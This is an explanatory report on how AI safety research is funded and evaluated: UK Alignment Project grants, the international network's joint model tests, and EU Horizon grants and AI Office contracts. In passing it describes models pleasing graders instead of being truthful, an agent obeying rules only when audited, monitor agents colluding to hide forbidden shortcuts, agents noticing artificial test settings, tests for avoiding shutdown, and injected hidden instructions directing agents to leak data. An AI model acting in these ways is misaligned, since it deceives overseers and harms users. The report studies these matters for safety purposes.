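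At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying how to make training more predictable. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. The process is like a ball rolling over hilly ground, where height represents the size of the error. With today's methods, the ball settles in one of many valleys, and researchers can't easily predict which one. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed a method called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball keeps its energy and its movements follow a known probability distribution.

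Suppose two valleys fit the training data equally well, one where the model has learned to give true answers and a simpler one where it has learned to give whatever answers please the person marking them. If the distribution showed an 80 per cent chance of ending up in the second valley, researchers would know before training that they had to change something. But real models have far too many possible solutions to list, and somebody still has to recognise which are safe. The team will also test whether a change to the transformer, the design behind most language models, makes training faster and improves performance. As with Kahn's physics data, that would help people who only want more capable systems.

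The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are working on the rules that surround AI systems in use. Part of their project concerns "memory design", which relies on developers being able to make an AI system forget, as employers can't do with their staff. An AI purchasing agent that remembers every past audit might work out when audits happen and follow the rules only then. Wiping its memory after each job would prevent this, but the agent would also lose any corrections it had received. The economists' models could help developers decide how much an agent should remember.

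In Canada, Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for provable guarantees when several AI agents work together. For example, suppose an agent gains 10 points from a forbidden shortcut if it goes undetected and loses 90 if a monitor catches it. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, the expected gain is 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p*, or 10 − 100*p*, which is negative when *p* is above 10 per cent. But if the monitor is another AI agent and gets a share of the gain for keeping quiet, *p* may fall to almost zero. A guarantee has to cover that kind of collusion, and it holds only if real agents respond to incentives as the model assumes.

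Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that starts to misbehave after release. He plans to build a statistical framework for doing this with few examples. A negative answer would also be useful, because it would show that companies cannot count on repairing a model after release and need stronger safeguards beforehand.

*MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's management science and engineering department, describes two further Stanford projects. Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce an AI system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi's team will study what data AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences.

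All these projects have published their aims, but most are too recent to judge by their results. A project that started when AISI announced the grants and ran for the recommended six to 24 months would end between August 2026 and February 2028. The first year of the Canadian grants ends in about early 2027.

### Company money and the independence of selection

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all sell AI systems or the computing that runs them, and all four support a fund for research on the risks of these systems. The fund has good reasons to take their money. The companies profit from the technology, so it is reasonable for them to help pay to make it safe, and OpenAI's £5.6 million would cover about 12 average-sized grants. A public body also runs the selection, which is better than letting each company choose the researchers who scrutinise it.

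A company that funds research could steer money away from work that might embarrass it. OpenAI states that its funding does not "influence the existing process", and the timing supports this. Full applications were due in October 2025, four months before the company's contribution became public, and by then experts had already reviewed a pool of proposals.

But this assurance comes from the funder itself and covers only OpenAI. Anthropic and AWS were partners from the start, and the rules let every funder score proposals by its own criteria. AISI could resolve the question by publishing which funders scored which proposals and who paid for each grant.

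Companies can also influence research without helping to select projects. AISI referred applicants to Anthropic's list of research problems. This is sensible because Anthropic knows the subject well, but it gives a company some influence over which problems seem important. Researchers who hope for another grant may also be reluctant to criticise a funder.

OpenAI's view of how to divide alignment research also deserves some scepticism, because few outsiders could check what a company claims about its own models if they did only theory. The company argues that the leading laboratories are well placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing, while independent researchers can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. It gives a good reason for funding theory, which is that today's methods may not work on future systems. The Alignment Project helps outsiders somewhat,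 since grantees can get credits for using commercial models, but such credits usually let researchers see a model's answers and not its internal workings.

Bengio is one of the seven members of the fund's advisory board, and LawZero, which he founded, received a grant from the fund. When AISI presented the LawZero project in February, it named Bengio as the founder but didn't mention that he advises the fund.

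None of this shows that Bengio had a part in the decision. The advisers' stated job is to guide the research focus, and the Selection Board Panel was responsible for the final decisions. But the UK government has described the project as "led by" its advisory board, which suggests a larger role. In its guidance for applicants, AISI promises only to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, without specifying when advisers must recuse themselves or whether they may see competing proposals.

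A ban on grants to advisers' organisations would be too strict, because alignment is a small field and the people best qualified to advise a fund often work for the groups best qualified to receive its money. A short public record of which advisers recused themselves from which decisions would take very little effort, and would protect Bengio as much as the unsuccessful applicants. It would also protect other advisers with outside ties, such as Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind.

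### What happened to the second round

In March, AISI was still telling readers of its research agenda to expect a second round in summer 2026. The round had not opened by mid-August, and AISI no longer planned to replace it that year. By August, it was telling readers only that other academic grants might become available.

Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July and on his first day abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had funded AISI and whose online portal had handled the applications. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's September notice, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), is first-hand evidence of the move. Responsibility for research funding went to a new business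 department, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*.

The reorganisation may have caused the missing round. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, estimates that a new department costs at least £15 million to set up, about as much as the Alignment Project had at its launch. A fund that depended on one department's budget and software could easily fall several months behind.

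But neither AISI nor the government has given that reason in its statements on the round, and there may be a simpler one. If the first round used up the whole £27 million, as the project's website indicates, a second round needed new pledges. The political signals were also mixed, since Kanishka Narayan, who had announced the first grants, stayed on as AI minister and gained a seat at cabinet meetings. Researchers who had spent the spring preparing proposals could not submit them.

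### NVIDIA's computing pledge

On 14 October 2026, the chip company NVIDIA promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, or about £37 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used in February, which is more than the Alignment Project's entire fund.

NVIDIA's pledge is separate from the Alignment Project. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* mentions AISI when describing Britain's ambitions, but NVIDIA's own announcement describes no role for AISI or the fund. Most of the pledged computing will go to the wider British safety research community, and the rest to Imperial College London and two laboratories, one led by Oxford and the other by University College London. The pledge is an in-kind contribution to one country, so adding it to the £27 million would be a mistake.

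The $250 million is also NVIDIA's own valuation of the computing. Researchers will use it through British cloud companies that are NVIDIA's partners, so the programme should bring business to firms that rent out NVIDIA's technology. Some of the research will use NVIDIA's own security software. The research could still produce useful safeguards, and academics often lack the computing to test their ideas on large models. But a British team with a good idea and no staff would still need a grant from elsewhere to pay salaries. When NVIDIA made the announcement, it had not yet agreed on the providers, the technical design or the commercial terms.

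## The network of AI safety institutes and its joint tests

The Network has no fund like the Alignment Project's, so its technical work depends on the staff, computing and software that members lend to joint tests. In July 2026 it still consisted of its ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

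In its mission statement of 21 November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, qualified each of its plans for research, testing, guidance and inclusion with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". No institute promised to share a particular result or join a particular test. This made the statement easy for ten governments to accept, and it leaves each of them free not to take part.

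Members contribute staff and software to the joint tests. For the third and largest exercise, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 contributors from nine members. Singapore ran many of the tests on Moonshot, its testing software, and Britain supplied a statistical tool. The United States took no part, but the participants used its published version of a hacking benchmark. Institutes also borrow people from elsewhere in government. For the second exercise, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) credits researchers at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency. A total of AI safety grants would not include any of this work.

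### The first exercise: one model, three sets of scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, to find out whether they could run the same tests and get the same results. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes three public benchmarks: school maths problems, reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and a test of the model's abilities in 14 languages. These benchmarks do not measure dangerous behaviour.

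At first, the institutes got different scores on the maths problems. Singapore's was 89.9 per cent, Britain's 94.8 and the United States' 96.4. All three had given the model eight solved examples and asked it to write out its reasoning, and two had used the same examples. Staff exchanged code, read the model's answers together and traced the gap to the limit on how much the model could write and the way the software picked the final answer out of the text. If the limit cuts a model off before it states its answer, a correct solution counts as wrong. After the institutes aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent.

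In the reading test, the institutes deliberately used different instructions. The United States asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time refining its instructions, and scored 82.7. Singapore and Britain used basic instructions and scored 77.5 and 73.3. Refining the instructions makes sense when testing for a dangerous ability, because a determined criminal will also try to get the best performance out of a model, but ordinary instructions are better for finding out how it treats ordinary users.

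The American institute ran the language test and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the institute had written the worked examples in English for every language, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that native speakers should help with future tests.

### The second exercise: ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which had a language strand and a smaller cybersecurity strand. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) gives the full results of the language strand. Singapore put about 700 prompts to two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though some languages had only part of the set. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy,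 intellectual property and jailbreaks (tricks to make a model ignore its rules). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for the exercise.

A third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the institutes then judged the answers in their own languages. When the model and the people disagreed, the human verdict counted. On average, 85.1 per cent of one tested model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. Answers in most languages were slightly less safe than those in English, but no language fell more than about 10 to 15 per cent behind. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them safely. Surprisingly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

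The testers learned more about the automated judge than about the models. In six of the ten languages, the judge disagreed with people on more than 5 per cent of answers, and the rate reached 18.9 per cent in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. Among 700 answers, a five-point safety gap between two languages amounts to 35 answers, while 18.9 per cent disagreement amounts to 132. Disagreement on that scale could easily hide a real gap or create a false one.

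The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer because it included a warning. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended talking to a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer as factual and cautious, but the human reviewer rejected it because it helped the user do the test.

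Translation also caused problems. Canada's reviewers assessed the Cantonese answers by the laws and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, using more reviewers and repeating every test several times. Their results come from a single run per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

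### The third exercise: agents

In July 2025 the Network published a test of AI agents working with tools such as email and file search. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This strand tested two models, a large closed one, which users can't download, and a smaller open one. Each model was given 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Testers had added Hindi to the earlier set of languages and dropped Cantonese and Malay. All the tools were simulated, so no real money moved when an agent sent stolen funds.

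The tasks were of three kinds. Some directly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but the agent came across a hidden instruction, such as a line in a file telling it to send private data to a stranger. The rest were innocent but risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

The larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. These rates are far below those of the second exercise, and Seah and colleagues cautiously suggest that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots. They may well be right, but the pass rate also measures competence. An agent failed if it refused an innocent task or, on some tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of innocent tasks failed in execution. The two exercises also used different models and tasks, so the drop in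 pass rates does not measure how much more dangerous agents are than chatbots.

The Farsi results show that a model can appear safe because it is incompetent. The smaller model did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. The Canadian reviewers found that the models were worse at carrying out harmful instructions in Farsi, but no more likely to recognise them. The reviewers therefore expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

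The two language models used as judges this time did worse than the judge in the second exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, they classified a task to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one as innocent. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the human reviewers.

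Some agents also detected that the setting was artificial. When told to produce a fake identity and an application for a US social security number, one agent complied and labelled its work an exercise that people should use responsibly. The testers counted at least seven such cases in English. They recommend more realistic tools to make this less likely.

### Hacking puzzles and faulty computers

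Britain led the cybersecurity strand. Together with Australia and the EU's AI Office, it tested two other open models on 119 puzzles in which an agent must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. The testers varied one setting at a time to see how much each changed the score. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Both models did much worse on the professional-level benchmark of 40 puzzles than on the other 79.

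Rewording the instructions or taking away a single tool made no significant difference. Doubling the text a model could process had almost no effect, because the model that kept reaching the limit was mostly repeating itself. Raising the "temperature", which makes answers more random, hurt one model and left the other largely unaffected. The detailed results and the closing list of findings differ on which model it hurt, probably because someone swapped two letters.

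Chance had a large effect on the results. Of the 79 easier puzzles, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same with 39. A single attempt could therefore make a model look harmless when an attacker with ten attempts would have succeeded. The uncertainty in the scores shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which gives later testers a rough idea of how many attempts they need.

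The testers also found faults in their own test setup. Using a keyword search, they found signs of trouble with the test computer, such as missing files or lost connections, in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail. In a hacking test, faults like this make a model look less capable than it is, so testers could underestimate the danger it poses.

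### Who runs the tests

The Singaporean and Korean institutes followed up the work on leaks with *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which used 12 routine office and web tasks, such as setting up a new employee, to look for five kinds of leak. Agents sometimes completed a task correctly while mishandling the data, according to a summary in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*, so a company that checks only whether the task was completed would miss these leaks.

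This was a project of two members, not the whole Network. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found only three exercises that the Network had published by October 2026. It records what each institute did in them.

| Member | Exercises led, in whole or part | Exercises in which it ran models | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | Test platform and guides for reviewers |
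| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | Cybersecurity tests |
| United States | 1 | 1 | First test in 14 languages |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | Translation and independent tests in Japanese |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | Independent tests in Mandarin |
| France | 0 | 1 | New agent tasks and an alternative judge prompt |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | Tests of how model size affects safety |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | Cybersecurity tests of agents |
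| Canada | 0 | 0 | Cantonese and Farsi analysis |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | Ten fraud tasks and Kiswahili analysis |

Kenya wrote new tasks on phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them, and the scoring followed Singapore's framework. Adan and colleagues argue that a country can contribute a lot this way and still be unable to run its own test. They want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one strand. National wealth doesn't fully explain the division, since Canada has no record of running models either. The records can't show whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles, and a published report may leave out some of what a smaller partner did.

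Letting one institute run everything on a single platform has a practical advantage, because it avoids the problem seen in the first exercise, where three expert teams got different scores from the same test. But the automated judges were least reliable in languages whose speakers had little or no control over the scoring. Kenyan reviewers could spot the errors in Kiswahili, but India, where most speakers of Hindi and Telugu live, isn't a member of the network.

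### From finding a fault to repairing it

Shared tests count as technical mitigation, but their effect on risk is indirect. When some models gave a warning and then helped anyway, the institutes found the pattern and described it with examples. The developer then has to change the model, for instance by training it on better examples in the languages where it fails, and someone has to test it again to check that the change worked and broke nothing else. Neither the second nor the third exercise included a new test of a corrected model.

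Vij and colleagues advise developers, for example, to add material originally written in other languages to their training and tests. They name the two models but don't say which got which score, and Seah and colleagues don't name the models at all. Anonymity probably makes cooperation easier, and the exercises were never meant to rank products. But a hospital choosing between the two models in the language test couldn't tell from the published results which one was safer.

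The timing of the tests also limits their effect. Meta, Mistral and Google had already released the models tested in the first two exercises, so the results came too late to delay a launch. A developer could apply the lessons to its next model, but anyone who had downloaded an open model could keep using the old version.

The more likely benefit is that the methods improve other tests, including those that institutes and companies run before a model's release. A team that reads transcripts and repeats its tests is less likely to mistakenly declare a model safe.

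### A new name and a coordinator

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science when its members met in San Diego in early December 2025. The UK government described the change as a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) placed it in a wider trend, as the British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names.

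The Network's record supports the government's account. Since the first exercise, members have given the quality of their methods priority over the results, so a name that refers to measurement describes their work better than the old name.

The argument that the Network has retreated from safety rests more on its purpose than on its methods. In 2024 the members set out to suggest solutions to the risks of advanced AI "in order to minimize harm". The British press release of 2025 uses the word "safety" only in the Network's old name, and both its text and the officials it quotes stress trust and adoption. A measurement body can report that an agent leaks passwords without taking a view on whether the company should release it. Joint testing has also slowed. The Network published three exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and none in the next 15 months.

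The network's change of name doesn't prove either side's case. Guidance that members have written since then could help people who test for serious dangers, and the Singapore–Korea project shows that some members still look for harmful behaviour. A fourth joint exercise on a serious risk would be better evidence of the members' commitment than restoring the old name.

Britain became the Network's coordinator at the same time. As coordinator, it mainly keeps members working on common methods, and in 2026 it led the work on detailed guidance.

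### What the members agree on, and what they don't

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement from San Diego and the members' other work. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report each evaluation separately. The purpose of the test should determine whether they measure a model's best or everyday performance. They should also check transcripts for faults, state how uncertain the results are, consider other languages and cultures, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

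Most of this is ordinary good science, but the joint exercises show why it needs to be written down. The first maths scores differed because nobody had aligned the settings in advance, and someone found the wrong file name by reading the transcripts.

Members finished their first full guidance document in time for their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. It is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test companies' models, and it supplements existing American guidance. According to the UK AI Security Institute, it covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, bringing out a model's abilities, keeping logs and finding errors.

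The San Diego talks left five questions open, and members wrote papers on three of them for Seoul. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, such as a customer service agent with its tools and data, rather than the model alone. It recommended using realistic test environments and measuring how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself. France's institute considered what to do when time and computing are short. It advised identifying the decision that depends on the test, starting with tests that need little of either, and testing further only if a warning sign appears. Canada argued for openness about methods, with exceptions for dangerous material.

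The members published no such paper on the other two questions. One is how flexible a standard report template should be. The other is whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. If a model solves half of a set of hacking puzzles, a government can't tell from that score alone whether a criminal could use the model to shut down a hospital. A risk model would list the steps in between, such as finding a way in and avoiding detection, so that testers could measure them. But public benchmarks often measure general performance rather than the risk of a particular harm, and requiring a risk model for each would rule out some useful science.

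### The money promised in 2024

The only known research funding announced with the Network came at its launch in November 2024, when the U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound and video made by AI. SIIA, an American software industry association, reported that the United States, South Korea and Australia had committed the money jointly with philanthropic organisations. The funding seems to have been parallel, with each funder managing its own share.

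The US Agency for International Development (USAID) promised $3.8 million, the largest annual contribution. ANSI's *US Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) describes this as one fiscal year's money for training, research and the use of responsible AI in the agency's partner countries. Only part of it was for research on synthetic content, so the headline total overstated the funding for that subject. South Korea, Australia and the philanthropic funders promised the rest, a little over $7 million. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reports that social scientists and humanities scholars could also receive grants, so not all the research would have been technical.

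Less than four months later, the US government dismantled USAID. Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* reports that on 10 March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the cancellation of 83 per cent of the agency's programmes, and that the administration laid off most of its 10,000 workers. There is no public confirmation that USAID paid any of the $3.8 million, and a promise made so shortly before the closure was unlikely to be kept.

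The closure did not directly affect the other funders, but no one has publicly confirmed their payments either. Until they publish what they paid and to whom, the $11 million should count as pledged rather than spent.

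## The European Union's research programmes and AI Office contracts

The European Union can make firmer commitments than a donor like USAID, whose pledge lasts only as long as one government keeps paying. The EU has its own budget, which member states agree for about seven years at a time. Its main research programme, Horizon Europe, runs from 2021 to 2027 and started with about €95.5 billion. EU officials can therefore publish a call knowing that the money is available, whereas the Alignment Project needed new pledges before it could hold a second round. However, EU officials settle the topics with member states well before anyone applies, and changing them midway is difficult.

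The EU funds technical work on AI risks in two main ways. Horizon Europe gives grants to groups of researchers, who propose their own methods and own their results. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act on the largest models, buys tests and tools it has specified in advance. The money for its main safety contracts comes from a different programme, Digital Europe, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. In that title, as in many EU documents, "GPAI" means general-purpose AI, not the Global Partnership on AI.

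### Research grants under Horizon Europe

A typical Horizon Europe project needs at least three independent organisations from three different countries, one of them an EU member. The Commission pays them all from one budget, so the funding is pooled.

The programme's safety work is hard to separate from its work on improving AI. Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants, reproduces an EU research call for general-purpose models that "align with European values and principles, including the AI Act". According to the same text, the work will also bring gains in robotics, healthcare, manufacturing and energy. A team could respond with a method for making models more honest or with a model that is more useful to factories, and the budget line would not show which one was funded.

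ELSA, a project from the programme's earlier calls, started in 2022 under the German research centre CISPA. It brought together universities and companies to work on secure and safe AI, and one of its aims was to give guarantees of robustness. An ordinary test might show that a few stickers don't stop a car from recognising a stop sign. A guarantee would be a proof that no change below a certain size can do so, though it wouldn't cover larger changes.

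SAFEXPLAIN, led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center with partners in Spain, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands, dealt with AI in cars, trains and spacecraft. Engineers in these industries have to show in advance that a system is safe, which is difficult when the system has learned its behaviour from examples. The project worked on ways to explain what such a system does and on designs that add checks to it. For example, a train's obstacle detector might run beside a simpler monitor that applies the brakes when the camera image looks unlike anything in the training data.

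TrustLLM, led by Linköping University in Sweden, has been developing open language models for the Germanic languages since 2023, with an emphasis on factual accuracy and fairness. Like the GPAI centres' multilingual project, it is only partly technical mitigation, because a better model of Icelandic is also a new product. None of the three projects was mainly meant to stop an advanced model from deceiving its overseers.

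### How countries outside the EU take part

A country outside the EU can become "associated" with Horizon Europe. Its researchers can then apply, lead projects and receive EU money on much the same terms as those in member states. The country pays an amount based on the size of its economy relative to the EU's, plus a smaller administrative fee. If its economy is 2 per cent the size of the EU's, it pays roughly 2 cents, before the fee, for every euro in the parts of the programme it joins.

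Britain has been associated with Horizon Europe since 2024. When Britain and the EU made the deal in September 2023, the Commission estimated that Britain would pay an average of almost €2.6 billion a year for Horizon Europe and the Copernicus satellite programme together. Canada joined Horizon Europe in 2024 and South Korea in 2025, but only for the part that funds joint research on global challenges and industry, including digital technology.

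Canada's money for the Alignment Project stays in Canada, but reviewers may award the country's contribution to Horizon to a laboratory in another country, such as Portugal. Canadian teams may win more than Canada contributed, but this is not guaranteed.

ELSA's partners included universities in Britain and Switzerland. Neither country was associated when the project began, so their governments had to cover the universities' costs. Organisations from other rich countries, such as the United States, can usually join a consortium but must normally pay their own costs.

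### How reviewers score a proposal

The Commission recruits independent experts to assess Horizon proposals, usually at least three for each. They read a proposal separately, then agree on a joint assessment. They score it from 0 to 5 on each of three criteria, which are the quality of the science, its likely impact, and the plan and team. A proposal normally needs at least 3 on each criterion and 10 in total. The Commission then funds proposals in order of rank until the money runs out.

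A proposal that scores 5 for science, 4.5 for impact and 2.5 for its plan fails because of the low plan score, despite a total of 12, while a proposal that scores 3.5 on every criterion passes with 10.5. This rule keeps out scientifically strong teams that can't run a project, but it may also favour safe proposals from large institutions that know how to write a plan. In a popular call, passing is rarely enough to win funding.

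Applicants receive their scores with written reasons and can ask for a review if they think the procedure went wrong. The Commission publishes the partners in each funded project and the EU contribution to each partner. This information is harder to find for the Alignment Project, which has a mixture of funders. In a one-stage call, reviewers read the full proposal, whereas the Alignment Project rejected about 700 applicants based on short summaries.

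During a project, the team reports at agreed intervals, and the Commission can have outside experts review the work. Officials can withhold payment for work the team hasn't done. Unlike the Alignment Project, Horizon Europe pays part of the grant in advance, which suits a small non-profit better. But the paperwork is so heavy that many consultants make their living from helping with it.

### Why the regulator needs tests

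The AI Office has a more specific need than a research programme does. The AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its failure or misuse could harm people across the EU, the provider must also assess and reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can do this.

The AI Office needs outside help because of three articles of the AI Act, according to the European Commission's tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (2025). Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether providers comply, and Article 92 lets it evaluate their models. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. Providers who break the rules can face fines of up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

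A company that faces a fine or a restriction will probably challenge the evidence. If the AI Office says that a model helps people break into computer networks, the company's lawyers will ask how the Office ran the test, how many times, and why the result matters. Judges would then hear the same arguments about settings and faulty test computers that arose in the Network's joint exercises. This is a good reason to pay for a documented method before the first dispute, even though the Office can also ask the company for its own test results.

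The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission (2026) gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in a reply reported by Agence Europe that compliance with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models would become mandatory from then on. Access gives the Office a large advantage over most university researchers, but the Office also needs people and software to use it.

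### The tender for technical assistance

The Commission divided the tender into six lots so that biologists, for example, didn't have to bid for work on hacking. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) gives the budget of each lot. The notice describes the risks only in general terms, so the last column gives illustrative examples of what a contractor might test.

| Lot | Budget | What a contractor might test |
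|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million | Whether a model gives a non-expert useful help with a weapon |
| Cyber offence | €2 million | Whether an agent can break into a protected network |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | Whether a model tries to avoid being shut down |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Whether a chatbot can talk people into a bad investment |
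| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Whether a model treats groups of people unfairly at scale |
| Interface for testing agents | €1.08 million | None: the lot buys software for running the other tests |

The lots add up to €9.08 million, matching the total in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The July tender listing in licitatia.ro's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (2025) gives an estimated value of €9.33 million. The Commission may have raised the budget of a lot between the two publications, or one of the figures may be wrong. Either way, the budget is about €9 million, though the prices in the signed contracts may differ.

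This is a small sum for what it has to cover. The budget for loss of control would pay for three or four average grants from Britain's Alignment Project. A grantee of that project may spend a year on a theorem about systems that don't exist yet, but an AI Office contractor has to produce something that an official can use on a model already on the market.

### What the contractors have to deliver

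The five lots on specific risks involve similar tasks in varying amounts. Contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. If one step in an attack on a power company is taking over more machines, the threshold for concern might be a model completing that step without help in three out of ten attempts.

The Network's members still disagree about whether an evaluation needs a risk model, but a regulator can hardly restrict a product without one. Even with a risk model, setting the threshold takes judgement, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether three successes in ten are too many and two are acceptable.

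Contractors then fit existing public tests into the risk model and develop new ones that remain "private to the Commission". They also write a standard procedure and a report template. Secrecy helps because a developer that has seen the questions can train its model on them and score well without making it any safer. But secret tests are harder for outsiders to correct, so a mistake like the wrong file name in the Network's third exercise could remain for years. Other countries also can't use the tests unless the Commission shares them.

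For harder questions, the AI Office can order extra work, such as red-teaming and uplift studies. In red-teaming, people attack a model to find out whether its safeguards hold. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Suppose 10 of 50 volunteers complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task using only a search engine, and 15 of another 50 succeed when they also have the model. With groups this small, the gap of 10 percentage points could easily be chance. The contractor would need nearly 300 people in each group to detect a true gap of that size reliably.

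Studies like this are expensive, and the CBRN budget is about €600,000 a year over three years. The contractors will probably have to rely mostly on automated tests and save human studies for the few models that look worrying.

The sixth lot covers the software, cloud support and methods for testing agents, which act in a browser or an operating system instead of just answering questions. This work is more important than its small budget suggests, because if the simulated computer keeps losing files, every test run on it will make the agent look less capable than it is.

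Most of this work counts as technical mitigation. The contracts also include regular briefings on new models and incidents, which are useful to the AI Office but count as advice.

### Who won the contracts

The winners are easiest to trace for two of the lots. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) announced that FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, would lead the work on CBRN risks. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. Three subcontractors add expertise in threat modelling, CBRN weapons and test development. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on harmful manipulation.

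The consulting firm Technopolis Group leads the lot on sociotechnical risks, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Besides the risk models and tests, it will design a "technical compliance toolkit". Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare the first code of practice for general-purpose AI. That experience should be useful, but it may also make the firm slower to notice where the rules fail.

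SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, complained in July 2025 that AI tenders kept going to the same consultants, who he said knew the paperwork better than the subject. He had an interest in saying so, though he offered to help with this tender for free. The results only partly support his complaint, because the consulting firm that won one lot had specialist partners, and a safety non-profit founded in 2022 won another.

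Small groups seem to need partners. SamuelK advised organisations with fewer than 15 people not to bid alone, and said bidders needed at least one substantial earlier project. He thought organisations from countries without access to the tender could still join as subcontractors, but he relied partly on an AI-generated summary of the rules.

This was SecureBio's second major government contract for tests of this kind, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026). Two members of the Network are thus paying the same organisation for biological threat tests. This may spread good methods between them, but a blind spot in SecureBio's approach could also affect both.

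### How long it takes

In May 2025, MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported that the tender had opened, but the Future of Life Institute's newsletter said the AI Office would "soon" be looking for contractors. The notice is dated 10 July on licitatia.ro, so what MLex reported in May was probably an advance announcement.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | MLex reports the tender |
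| 10 July 2025 | Publication date of the notice on licitatia.ro |
| 25 August 2025 | Deadline for bids |
| January 2026 | Technopolis holds its first meeting with the Commission |
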